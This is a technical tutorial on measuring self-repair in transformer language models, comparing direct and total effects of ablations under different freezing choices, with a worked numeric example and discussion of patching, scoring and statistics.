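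Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe the method for any set of senders and any set of receivers. In their summary, the receivers recompute in the third pass, so receivers in later layers can pick up changes from those in earlier layers. Wang and colleagues' version prevents this. The difference would matter for the name movers, since 10.0 is in a later layer than 9.6 and 9.9.

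The choice of receiver can change which senders look important. Merullo and colleagues repeated the IOI analysis on the larger GPT-2 medium, where head 19.1 lowers the logit of the name it attends to. The heads that most affected head 19.1's queries (16.0, 18.2 and 18.9) were mostly different from those that affected the ordinary mover heads.

Path patching can also compare the routes by which a single component affects the output. In the greater-than task, patching only MLP layer 8's direct route to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching its routes through later MLP layers lowered it by 39%. For MLP layer 10, the drops were 56% and 16%, respectively. Layer 8 therefore affects the output mainly by supplying information to later layers.

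For self-repair, the most useful application of path patching is distinguishing two cases that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In the first, a component affects the output only through a later component. In the second, it writes to the output directly, and the later component also reads its signal and strengthens or cancels it. Patching whole components cannot distinguish these cases, but path patching can, because the component has a direct path to the output only in the second. The running example is the second case, with M as the later component that partly cancels the signal.

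### Paths as separate copies of the input

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths through a network. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Giving every occurrence its own label makes it possible to change one path without touching the others:

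$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If we change only $x_1$ to another input $x'$, the output changes by $f_0(x') - f_0(x)$, which is the direct effect of replacing $f_0$'s output. The later layer $f_1$ still receives $f_0(x)$, so its output stays the same, as if we had frozen it. Changing only $x_3$ gives the effect of $f_0$ through $f_1$, and changing both gives the total effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the output with some paths changed is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

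Writing out every path is impractical for a real model. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers, which gives $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, paths even at a single position. Caching avoids most of this work because many paths share the same intermediate values. Using the same replacement prompt for all the changed paths also helps, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend it for another reason. Suppose three components compute the same thing and a later one averages them. Replacing their outputs with outputs from three different prompts would produce an average that no single prompt would give, and later components might respond to it unusually.

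Testing every pair of sender and receiver still takes a lot of compute. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a faster method, attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching from two forward passes and one backward pass. Edge attribution patching extends this method to the connections between components. Direct effects on the logits need neither approximation, because the unembedding shortcut is exact and requires no backward pass.

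### Implementation errors and how to catch them

Most mistakes in freezing produce a plausible number and no error message. In the table, the component is helpful, its direct effect is negative, and later components partly offset its loss. A positive error makes the direct effect less negative than it should be.

| Mistake | What comes out | Error in the direct effect | Consequence for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
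| Freezing the wrong token positions, so that later components recompute at the last one | The total effect, or close to it | Positive | Close to zero |
| Letting the final scale recompute unnoticed | The direct effect plus the response of the scale | Usually positive | Usually too small |
| Caching the "clean" activations while the sender's ablation is still active | The total effect | Positive | Zero |
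| Restoring the sender's clean value along with the others | Zero | Positive | Negative, so compensation looks like further damage |
| Freezing later components at their values from the replacement prompt | The direct effect plus unrelated differences between the prompts | Either sign | Unpredictable |

Position errors often come from padding. When prompts of different lengths share a batch, software usually adds filler tokens to the shorter ones. If the filler is at the end, the last index holds a filler token for those prompts instead of their last word.

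The basic sanity check is to run the whole procedure with the sender's own clean value as the replacement. The output must then equal the clean output, apart from rounding. The clean logits used for this comparison should come from a fresh run with every intervention switched off. If the cache was recorded with the ablation still active, its activations and logits are consistent with each other, so a comparison against the cached logits will pass when it should fail.

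This check cannot detect a failure to freeze, because when the sender has its clean value, later components compute their clean values whether or not they are frozen. To test the freezing itself, the researcher can compare a real ablation with the unembedding shortcut. In the running example, both must give −2.0. The researcher can also ablate a component only at an earlier position, which must leave the logits at the last position unchanged.

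## Measuring the total effect and computing the gap

The total effect takes one more run. The researcher gives the sender the same replacement value as in the frozen run, overwrites nothing else, and lets the model finish. In the notation of the earlier pseudocode:

```
free = run(prompt, overwrite = {sender: new[sender]},
           save = component outputs, final scale, logits)

total_effect = score(free.logits) - score(clean.logits)
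gap          = total_effect - direct_effect
```

In the running example, head A again drops from 2 to 0, but B and M now follow their rules. B rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0 = 1.0, and M becomes −0.3 × (0 + 1.0) = −0.30.

| Run | A | B | M | Everything else | Logit | Change from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0.2 | −0.66 | 1 | 2.54 | |
| A ablated, B and M frozen | 0 | 0.2 | −0.66 | 1 | 0.54 | −2.00 (direct effect) |
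| A ablated, B and M free | 0 | 1.0 | −0.30 | 1 | 1.70 | −0.84 (total effect) |

The gap is −0.84 − (−2.00) = 1.16. Ablating A takes away 2 logits, and the model ends up only 0.84 worse off. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair by the same subtraction:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

The formula does not mention any later component, so a researcher can compute the gap without knowing what produces it.

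Total effects have no shortcut like the unembedding one, so measuring them for all 156 components in GPT-2 small takes 156 runs per replacement prompt, or 2,340 runs for 15 prompts.

### What the two measurements must share

The gap isolates the response of later components only if the two ablated runs are otherwise identical. Any other difference between the runs changes the gap by its full effect.

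Suppose a researcher measures A's direct effect with zero ablation but its total effect with mean ablation, and A's average contribution is 0.5. With A at 0.5, B is 0.8, M is −0.39 and the logit is 1.91, so the total effect is −0.63. Subtracting the zero-ablation direct effect of −2.0 gives a gap of 1.37. With mean ablation for both measurements, the direct effect is −1.5 and the correct gap is 0.87. The mismatch adds 0.5 to the gap because mean ablation leaves that much of A in place.

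The size of an ablation can also vary from prompt to prompt. Ahmad and colleagues work with pairs of statements, one true and one false, and describe every replacement value $v$ as a dose:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the component's two activations on the pair, and $\Delta$ is the activation on the other statement minus the activation on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the component its value from the other statement. If a hypothetical neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, zero ablation on the true statement is a dose of −2. If the values are instead 3 and 2, the dose is −5. Gaps from zero, mean and resample ablation can therefore differ without any of them being wrong, but a direct effect from one method cannot be combined with a total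 effect from another.

It is safest to store the replacement as a fixed vector. To produce similar damage in models of different sizes, Gupta and colleagues sometimes scaled down the output of the last head on their list instead of fixing it. In Pythia-1.4B, this head's output still depended on its input, so the amount removed changed by about 0.05 logits when they held other heads at their clean values.

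The prompts, the ablated positions, the scored position and the output score must match too. If a head's direct effect is measured on one set of prompts and its total effect on another, the gap will include the difference between the sets. The same problem arises if one measurement uses a single token's logit and the other uses the difference between two tokens' logits.

### Which components account for the gap

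Because the logits are a sum, the researcher can divide the gap exactly among the components that produced it. Let $a_j = u \cdot c_j / s$ be component $j$'s contribution to the score in the clean run. Let $a_j'$ be its contribution in the free ablated run, still divided by the clean scale $s$. The clean score is the sum of all the $a_j$, plus the embedding's contribution and a constant. The ablated score is the same sum with $a_j'$ in place of $a_j$, plus a remainder $N$, which arises because the ablated run actually divides by a different scale. Subtracting one from the other gives

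$$TE = \sum_j (a_j' - a_j) + N$$

The embedding and every component that is not downstream of the sender drop out, since the ablation cannot change them. The sender's own term is the direct effect. Moving it to the left leaves

$$TE - DE = \sum_{j\ \text{downstream}} (a_j' - a_j) + N$$

The gap is the total change in what later components contribute, plus the normalisation remainder $N$. In the running example, B's contribution changes by 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.80 and M's by −0.30 − (−0.66) = 0.36. $N$ is zero because the example keeps the scale fixed, so the gap is 0.80 + 0.36 = 1.16.

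Rushing and Nanda use this identity to divide self-repair among attention heads, MLP layers and the final LayerNorm. They get the LayerNorm share by subtracting the other two from the gap, so the identity holds automatically, and an error in any measured term would end up in that share. A researcher who saves the scale from the ablated run can calculate $N$ separately and then use the identity to check the whole experiment. In Gupta and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2 XL, the two sides agreed to within 0.004 logits.

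McGrath and colleagues start from the later layers instead. Their compensatory effect adds up the changes in contribution after an ablation of attention layer $m$, in a model with $L$ layers:

$$CE = \sum_{l=m+1}^{L} \Delta DE(\text{attention}_l) + \sum_{l=m}^{L} \Delta DE(\text{MLP}_l)$$

Here $\Delta DE$ is a layer's contribution in the ablated run minus its contribution in the clean run. The MLP sum starts at $m$ because each MLP layer in their model follows the attention layer with the same number. If the ablated layer is an MLP layer, both sums start at $m+1$. The formula has no term for the scale, so if all contributions use the clean scale, the gap equals $CE + N$.

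The terms can differ in sign. In Pythia-1B, Gupta and colleagues ablated heads that find the correct name in the prompt and promote it, which removed 0.795 logits of direct contribution. The remaining attention heads, apart from those that suppress names, then contributed 1.106 more than before. MLP layers contributed 0.085 less and the suppressing heads 0.045 less, while the scale added 0.045. The last four changes sum to a gap of 1.021 logits, which exceeds the 0.795 removed, so the model favoured the correct name by 0.226 more than in the clean run.

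The gap is a net figure, so it can be zero even when downstream components respond, provided their changes cancel. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final MLP layer change a little when they ablate a head, and that these changes largely cancel. The few neurons that compensate most can together account for more than 100% of the gap, because other neurons offset part of their effect.

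The identity also shows which component wrote each change, but not what caused it. In the running example, M's 0.36 is the sum of 0.60 because A no longer contributes and −0.24 because M offsets B, which is now larger.

### Reading the signs

The sign of the gap means little without the direct effect, so the table lists both. The figures below are invented, except in the case of partial repair, which is the running example.

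| Direct effect | Total effect | Gap | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | No net response |
| −2.0 | −0.84 | 1.16 | Partial repair |
| −2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | Full repair |
| −2.0 | +0.3 | 2.3 | Overcorrection |
| −2.0 | −2.6 | −0.6 | Downstream breakage |
| +1.0 | +0.4 | −0.6 | Partial compensation for removing a harmful component |
| +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | Later components add to the improvement |

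A gap of −0.6 appears twice, once as further damage and once as compensation.

A component can still be important when downstream components fully compensate for its ablation. The component here contributed 2 logits directly to the output in the clean run, and ablating it would have lowered the output by 2 logits if no downstream component had responded. Rushing and Nanda ask whether to call such a component irrelevant, or important but compensated for, and think it is unclear what its "true effect" is. Reporting both the direct and total effects avoids choosing between these descriptions.

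Averaging can hide compensation altogether. For example, a head might add 1 logit to the correct token on half of all prompts and subtract 1 on the other half, with later components always offsetting half of the loss or gain. The gap is +0.5 on the first half and −0.5 on the second, so its average is zero. The average direct effect is also zero, which is a sign that the two kinds of prompt should be separated before averaging.

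The labels in the table do not apply if the direct effect is close to zero on every prompt, as it was for the early MLP layers that Poonia and Jain patched.

### Choosing the output score

On ordinary text, Rushing and Nanda score the token that comes next in the text. McGrath and colleagues score the token that the model ranks first in the clean run, and they keep scoring that token after the ablation even if another one then ranks higher. The choice matters when the model is wrong, because a head that promotes the mistaken top token counts as helpful if we score that token, but may count as useless or harmful if we score the correct one.

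If the score is a single token's logit, the researcher has to centre it for both the direct and total effects by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. Centring only the direct effect would add any change in the average logit to the gap, so a later component could appear to compensate just by raising every logit equally.

A difference between two logits needs no centring, and it suits tasks with an obvious wrong answer, such as IOI. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it after comparing scores on several tasks. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when scores disagree, and they also advise looking at the two logits separately. A gap of 1 on the IOI task could mean that later heads raise the "Mary" logit by 1 or lower the "John" logit by 1, and these probably involve different mechanisms.

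When a question has more than two possible answers, the researcher can compare the correct answer's logit with an average. Poonia and Jain subtract the mean logit of all four options in a multiple-choice question, so a component's measured effect also includes how much it lowers the logits of the wrong options. For true-or-false questions, Ahmad and colleagues average over several spellings of each answer, such as "true", "True" and "TRUE". They use means instead of sums because the number of spellings that form a single token varies between models.

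The choice of comparison token can change the apparent mechanism. In the four smaller Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues studied, the correct name's average lead over the other name peaked before the final layer and then fell, which made late components appear to suppress the correct name. When they compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead, the lead peaked at the final layer.

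Probabilities are a poor measure of the gap. Suppose the logit in the running example is the logit difference between the only two possible answers. The frozen run then gives the correct answer a probability of 63% and the free run 85%, a gap of about 21 percentage points. If something unrelated adds 3 logits to all three runs, B and M respond as before, but the gap shrinks to 2 points. Contributions are also not additive in probability, so the accounting identity no longer holds.

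Measuring effects by probability can also miss harmful components. When Zhang and Nanda patched single heads on the IOI task, using prompts with the names swapped, they detected both negative name movers with the logit difference but only one with probability.

Probabilities are still worth reporting alongside logits. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, notes that logit scales often differ between models, whereas probabilities always run from 0 to 1. Probabilities also show whether a change is specific to the answer or affects the whole vocabulary.

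The KL divergence measures how far the ablated model's whole output distribution is from the clean one. It is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish overcorrection from damage.

### Averaging and selecting tokens

The effects measured by resample ablation vary with the replacement prompt. It is best to compute the gap separately for each replacement and then average, because much of the variation is common to both effects and cancels in the subtraction. In the running example, the total effect is always 0.42 times the direct effect, so using independent replacements for the two measurements would make the variance of the gap across replacements about 3.5 times as large.

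Results still vary between prompts after averaging over replacements. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that importance scores depend on the sampled inputs and replacements, yet researchers seldom report uncertainty for the circuits they find. Gupta and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their prompts and recomputing the averages. They resample whole templates because prompts from the same template are not independent. Their intervals measure how much the result depends on the prompts, but not how much it would change if someone retrained the model.

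Most heads do little on most tokens of general text, so Rushing and Nanda keep, for each head, only the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect is largest. This is a sensible way to study a head when it is active, but the result does not describe its behaviour on the other 98%. When one head strongly promotes the correct token, other components probably do too, and Rushing and Nanda therefore expect this selection to exaggerate the part of self-repair that comes from normalisation.

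Selecting tokens by the size of the response is riskier. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, which means using the same data to choose the cases and to measure the effect in them. In one experiment, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which the last MLP layer compensated most, and found that individual neurons were responsible for much of the compensation. That is a good way to find a mechanism, but measuring only those tokens would greatly overstate how much the layer usually compensates.

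Using separate data for selection and measurement solves this problem. Gupta and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to choose which heads to ablate, how strongly to ablate them and which responding heads to study, and then measured the effects on 2,000 new prompts.

### Ratios, slopes and scatter plots

In the running example, later components repair 1.16/2.00, or 58%, of the damage. Averaging this percentage across tokens can be misleading, because a token with a tiny direct effect can dominate the average. Suppose a second token has a direct effect of only −0.01 and a gap of 0.2. Its repair is 2,000%, and the average over the two tokens is 1,029%.

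Rushing and Nanda ran into such extreme values when they calculated how much of a head's direct effect the final LayerNorm repairs, so they kept only the tokens with large direct effects and clipped each percentage to between 0 and 100. Clipping introduces its own bias. If repair is 150% on half of the tokens and −150% on the other half, the true average is zero, but the clipped values average 50%. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their resulting figure of 30% could partly mean that LayerNorm repairs more than the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens. Circuit research has a similar problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that a circuit's extremely bad scores on individual prompts often result from how the score is defined, not from a fault in the circuit.

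Dividing by the total effect is worse. Medical researchers often report this ratio as the "proportion mediated", the share of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable. In the running example it would be 1.16/(−0.84), or −138%, and under full repair it would be undefined because the total effect would be zero. *manymome*, a software package for mediation analysis, calculates the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign, which excludes compensation because its direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, recommends reporting the indirect effect itself with a confidence interval in such cases.

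Gupta and colleagues average first, then divide. For the two tokens above, this gives a total gap of 1.36 over a total direct effect of 2.01, or 68%, and the tiny direct effect no longer dominates the result. The method still fails if the average direct effect is near zero, as it can be for a head that helps on some tokens and hurts on others. It is therefore better to report the average direct effect, total effect and gap in logits, and to add a percentage only if the average direct effect is clearly different from zero.

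Rushing and Nanda make a scatter plot of each token's change in logit against the head's clean contribution, which shows differences between tokens that an average would hide. Without compensation, the points lie on the line $y = -x$. For a helpful head, partial repair puts a point between this line and the horizontal axis, overcorrection puts it above the axis, and downstream breakage puts it below the line.

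The slope of a regression line summarises such a plot in one number. If we plot the total effect against the direct effect, a slope of 1 means no compensation and a slope of 0 means full compensation on average. The slope in the running example is 0.42. McGrath and colleagues instead relate the compensatory effect to the direct effect, and interpret a slope below 1 as incomplete repair.

Plotting the gap against the direct effect can make compensation look more regular than it is, because the direct effect is part of the gap. Statisticians call this mathematical coupling. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* describes the standard demonstration, in which $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated random numbers, but $X$ and $Y - X$ have a correlation of about −0.71, and regressing $Y - X$ on $X$ gives a slope of −1. If $X$ is the direct effect and $Y$ is the total effect, the plot would suggest consistent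 full repair even if the total effects varied widely. Plotting the total effect against the direct effect makes that variation visible.

Coupling can even make compensation appear where there is none, if the two measurements use different random replacements. Suppose no later component responds to a head, and the replacements' contributions have a quarter of the variance of the head's clean contributions. If both measurements use the same replacements, the slope of the total effect on the direct effect is correctly 1. If they draw replacements independently, the slope falls to 0.8, and the head appears to be 20% repaired.

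## How the choice of frozen components changes the answer

Measuring a direct effect, as defined so far, requires freezing everything after the ablated component, including the final scale. Many papers report "direct effects" measured with fewer components frozen, and each unfrozen component adds routes from the ablated component to the output. In the running example, only two components come after head A, so we can easily try every combination of frozen components.

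| Frozen | B | M | Logit | Effect of ablating A | Total effect minus this effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | −0.30 | 1.70 | −0.84 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.06 | 1.14 | −1.40 | 0.56 |
| M | 1.0 | −0.66 | 1.34 | −1.20 | 0.36 |
| B and M | 0.2 | −0.66 | 0.54 | −2.00 | 1.16 |

When B is frozen and M is free, ablating A removes the 2 logits that M was partly cancelling, so M subtracts 0.06 instead of 0.66. This change offsets 0.60 of the loss, and the measured effect is −1.40. A researcher who reported −1.40 as the direct effect would get a gap of 0.56, less than half of the 1.16 that full freezing gives. The −1.40 correctly measures the effect of ablating A when B cannot respond, but it includes M's response, which full freezing would count in the gap.

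Real models offer far more choice. In GPT-2 small, 24 heads and three MLP layers come after name mover 9.9, so there are $2^{27}$, or about 134 million, possible frozen sets, not counting the choice of how to treat the scale.

### Which routes each number includes

Researchers use only a few of these sets. The last column shows the total effect minus the number.

| What stays frozen | Routes the number includes | What the gap then measures |
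|---|---|---|
| Every later component and the final scale | Only the component's own output, straight to the logits | The response of all later components and the scale |
| Every later component, but not the scale | The straight route, plus the rescaling of the whole final sum | Mostly the response of later components |
| Later attention heads only | The straight route, plus routes through MLP layers and normalisation | The response of later heads, and what MLP layers make of it |
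| Suspected backups only | Every route except those through the suspects | The response of the suspects, and what later components make of it |
| Attention patterns and normalisation denominators | The straight route, plus routes through MLP layers and through the values that heads copy | Changes in where heads attend and in the scales |
| Nothing | Every route | Zero |

In the original work on IOI, Wang and colleagues freeze only the attention heads. They call a path direct if it runs through residual connections and MLPs but not through another head. In the running example their method would give −1.40, because it freezes B, a head, but not M, an MLP layer. If an MLP layer erases part of what a head writes, this method counts the erasure in the head's "direct" effect and not in the gap. This is a concern because McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that erase what heads write.

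Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers alone because they wanted to understand the heads. GPT-2 small still did the task well after they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. So these layers matter as a group, but the experiment doesn't measure how much they add to or subtract from the name movers' published effects.

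Researchers who adopted path patching did not always describe it the way they applied it. Merullo and colleagues describe the general method as restoring every downstream component except the receivers to its stored value, but in their experiments they let the MLP layers recompute, following Wang and colleagues. Hanna and colleagues instead treat each MLP layer as a separate node, so they can patch what MLP layer 10 sends to the logits without changing what layer 11 receives. If only attention heads were frozen, the two routes they compared for MLP layer 8, straight to the logits and through later MLP layers, would both count toward one "direct" effect.

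Some papers describe their method in a way that fits more than one choice of frozen components. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), a study of how models complete syllogisms, explains path patching as "freezing non-targeted activations", which could mean all later components or only the heads. *HydraHead* (2026) states that activation patching measures a component's direct effect, with all other components kept at their clean values, which taken literally means that every other component is frozen. But activation patching normally lets later components recompute, in which case it measures the total effect.

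Rushing and Nanda compared full freezing with freezing everything except the scale, and found that the free scale alone recovers a significant part of the lost logit. Leaving only the scale free looks like the smallest possible departure from full freezing, and researchers long treated it as a technicality.

### Freezing where a head attends

A researcher can also freeze only a head's attention pattern (how much weight it gives each position) and let the values it copies change. Suppose a later head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.3, and the value there adds 2 logits at full weight. The head then contributes 0.6 logits. If ablating a name mover raises that weight to 0.8, the head contributes 1.6 logits. Freezing the attention pattern keeps the contribution at 0.6, so the head no longer compensates.

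On the IOI task, freezing attention patterns blocks nearly all compensation by backup heads. A name mover writes at the last position, and ablating it cannot change earlier positions because heads attend only to the current position and those before it. The value a later head would copy from "Mary" is therefore the same with or without the ablation. The later head can respond only by changing its attention pattern or through what it copies from the last position itself.

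The best-known method that freezes attention patterns and normalisation denominators is the attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLP layers of Anthropic's models with a trained substitute made of "features", units that are mostly inactive and often easy to interpret. The method holds the attention patterns and denominators at their observed values for a given prompt, so the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, which the graph shows as edges. An edge covers the route along the residual stream and every route through the values that attention heads copy, but it excludes routes through other features, which appear as several edges in a row.

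Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph does not explain why a head attends where it does. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but this edge is uninformative. The graph omits the interesting step, in which a head finds the word that followed "Aunt" last time, because that step happens in the attention pattern. Ameisen and colleagues report that this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

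They test the graphs by changing features in the original model, and these tests also freeze some components. A feature may write to several layers, and what it adds at one layer may already cause some of what appears at the next, so adding its output at every layer would count that part twice. To avoid this, they use a method they call constrained patching. They compute the altered MLP outputs once, hold the MLP layers in a chosen range at those outputs, and let later MLP layers recompute. They also keep attention patterns fixed throughout.

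The width of the range changes the result. In one prompt, the model must complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". The features for "Analytics" act mostly through other features from layer 13 onwards, which promote parts of the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing an "Analytics" feature to level off before the range reaches layer 13 and then to shrink, because a wider range holds those later features at their old activity. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range, which captures their responses, but errors build up because it repeatedly translates between features and activations.

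Freezing also makes part of the test too easy. With attention fixed, an edge between two features describes a linear effect, so changing one feature is almost certain to change the other as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat only the later, knock-on effects as a real test, on which the graphs do less well. One layer after a change, the substitute and the original model respond in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies compound over further layers. The size of the response is less accurate than its direction, and they suspect the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause. Because the gap between direct and total effects is a difference in size, this method is poorly suited to measuring it.

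A later experiment on the "Aunt Sally" prompt suggests that freezing attention patterns prevents some compensation. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) picked the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt. They then weakened the signal that makes these heads attend to the name, until the model suggested other names for an aunt. They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, but in fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They attribute the difference to the Hydra effect, in which a later head starts attending to the name when an earlier one stops. They report this in a footnote about a single kind of prompt and did not follow it up, but it is what one would expect if much compensation takes place in the attention patterns.

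The choice also matters for narrower interventions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) studies patches that change an activation only along one direction found by training. Such a patch can make a later head attend more to a position even when replacing the whole activation would not change the head's attention. Freezing the attention weights separates this side effect from any effect that passes through the values.

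### Dividing the gap between B and M

B and M together close a gap of 1.16. To find out how much of the gap each one closes, we can start with both frozen and release them one at a time, but the answer depends on which we release first.

| Order of release | Effect after each step | Credit to B | Credit to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then M | −2.00, −1.20, −0.84 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| M, then B | −2.00, −1.40, −0.84 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

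Once M is free, it cancels 0.24 of B's increase of 0.80. The two orders differ only in whether they subtract this 0.24 from M's contribution (if B is released first) or from B's (if M is released first).

If we release components in the order the model computes them, each released component receives the same input as in the free run, because everything before it is already free. Its credit is therefore the change in what it writes, so this order reproduces the accounting identity from the previous section.

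Experiments that test one component at a time can underestimate or overestimate the total compensation. Suppose one researcher lets everything respond, then freezes only B in one run and only M in another. The credits are 0.56 and 0.36, which sum to 0.92. Another researcher freezes everything, then releases only B in one run and only M in another, and gets 0.80 and 0.60, which sum to 1.40. The first would wrongly conclude that some other component must also be compensating, and the second that B and M together overshoot the gap, because the first sum omits the 0.24 and the second counts it twice.

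Averaging over all orders gives 0.68 for B and 0.48 for M. These are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. They always add up to the total, but no single experiment measures them, and the 27 components after head 9.9 can be ordered in about $10^{28}$ ways. Deciding what the credit is for is usually more informative. The 0.80 is right for a claim about how B changed, while the 0.56 is how much worse the model would do if B had not changed.

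The order of release doesn't matter among components that run in parallel, such as heads in the same layer or neurons in the same MLP layer, as long as everything after them is frozen. None of them receives another's output, so each gets the same credit whenever it is released.

### Layers, heads, neurons and positions

How finely we divide the model affects the result only when some components are left free. Under full freezing, holding an attention layer at its clean output has the same result as holding each of its 12 heads. Freezing an MLP layer blocks the net change of all its neurons. Many of these changes cancel, so freezing only the neurons that compensate most can lower the logit further than freezing the entire layer.

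Choosing which neurons to freeze is also hard. Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M and, for each of the tokens with the most self-repair, identified the ten neurons in the last MLP layer that repaired the most. No neuron made the top ten on more than 16% of these tokens. A fixed list drawn from a few prompts would therefore miss most of the compensation on other prompts, while a new list for each token would select neurons using the same response it is meant to measure. Freezing the whole layer avoids both problems but doesn't show which neurons compensated.

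The frozen set must also specify token positions. Wang and colleagues count a head at each position as a separate node, and their 26-head circuit uses only 1.1% of the head-position pairs in GPT-2 small. Ablating a duplicate token head has no effect on the prediction if we freeze all later heads at the last position. If we freeze them only at the second "John", the change still reaches the prediction, because the S-inhibition heads at the last position attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51 and move information from there to the last position.

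*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that many automated circuit searches treat a component as equally relevant at every position, so they cannot capture mechanisms that differ between positions or connect them. When prompts vary in length, the fourteenth token may play a different role in each. The paper therefore uses a schema to label stretches of text that have the same role in each prompt, such as the second mention of the subject. A researcher who wants to freeze a head only at the second name needs the same kind of labels.

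### Clean values or altered values

Freezing components at their clean values or at other values can change the result only if a later component can still recompute. Even then, the choice may make no difference. In the running example with M free, ablating A lowers the output by 1.40 logits whether B is held at 0.2 or at 1.0, because M's rule is linear. The choice would matter if M removed 30% of only the part of A + B that exceeds 1. Ablating A would then lower the output by 1.64 logits with B held at 0.2, but by 1.40 with B held at 1.0. Real MLP neurons have similar thresholds, and attention weights are also nonlinear.

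The safest rule is to freeze components at their values from the run that the measurement starts from. For an ordinary ablation this is the clean run, but the starting point can also be an altered model. To find the backup heads, Wang and colleagues first removed the three name movers and then repeated their path patching experiment on the altered model, so the frozen heads kept the values they take when the name movers are missing. With this starting point, the backups had clear effects of their own, and negative name mover 10.7 slightly helped the correct answer. Neither result would have appeared with the heads frozen at their clean values.

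### States that no prompt produces

Rushing and Nanda raise the general objection that ablation can put a model into a combination of internal activations that no input would cause. The model was not trained on such states, so it may behave erratically in them. Freezing seems to make this worse, because one component is removed while all the later ones produce the outputs they would have produced with it present.

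Under full freezing, however, almost no computation on that mixed state affects the result. The frozen components receive it, but the procedure replaces their outputs with the clean ones. The scale is also fixed, so the only step left is multiplication by the unembedding matrix, which is linear and so cannot behave erratically. The unembedding shortcut can therefore give the same number without running the model on the mixed state. For resample ablation, every value in the calculation comes from an ordinary run on an ordinary prompt.

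Freezing only some components can give a free component inputs that the model could never produce by itself. With B frozen and M free, M receives A = 0 and B = 0.2, but without freezing, B equals 1 whenever A is 0. M's output of −0.06 is therefore a response to an impossible input. This does no harm in the example because M follows the same simple rule for every input, but an MLP layer with thousands of neurons might respond unpredictably.

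The total effect has its own problem. Although the later components all respond to one another normally, they are responding to a change that may be unnatural. Rushing and Nanda suspect that some self-repair is only a by-product of this, and if so, the gap includes that self-repair too. The problem therefore affects the free run and the partly frozen runs most, and full freezing hardly at all.

They suggest three precautions: avoiding zero ablation, freezing the normalisation, and using path patching instead of patching whole components. Freezing the normalisation fits the argument here because it leaves one fewer function that can react to the unusual state. Path patching disturbs only chosen receivers, but each of them then gets one input from the new prompt and the rest from the original, a combination it may never have received before.

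A fully frozen run creates a situation that never otherwise occurs, but it is useful for measuring the component's own share of the output. It does not predict how the model would behave without the component, so we need the free run for that, despite its risks.

### Averaging over frozen sets

All these choices assume that the researcher knows which components to freeze. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, try to avoid this assumption by averaging over many sets of frozen components. They borrow an idea from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so a simple comparison with and without her throw shows no effect. The comparison does show an effect if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. A fact held fixed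 in this way is called a witness.

In a language model, the witnesses are downstream components pinned at their values from the starting prompt. Let $Z$ be the set of components to patch, $z(x')$ their values on another prompt, and $W$ the witnesses, with clean values $w(x)$. The score is

$$Y(x) - Y(x \mid do(Z=z(x'),\, W=w(x)))$$

This score is the negative of the total effect when there are no witnesses, and the negative of the direct effect when the witnesses include everything downstream. The witness-integrated set effect, or WISE, is the average of such scores over randomly drawn $Z$ and $W$. If we patch only A in the running example, the score is 0.84 with no witnesses and 2.00 with both B and M pinned. It averages 1.30 when we pin one of the two at random.

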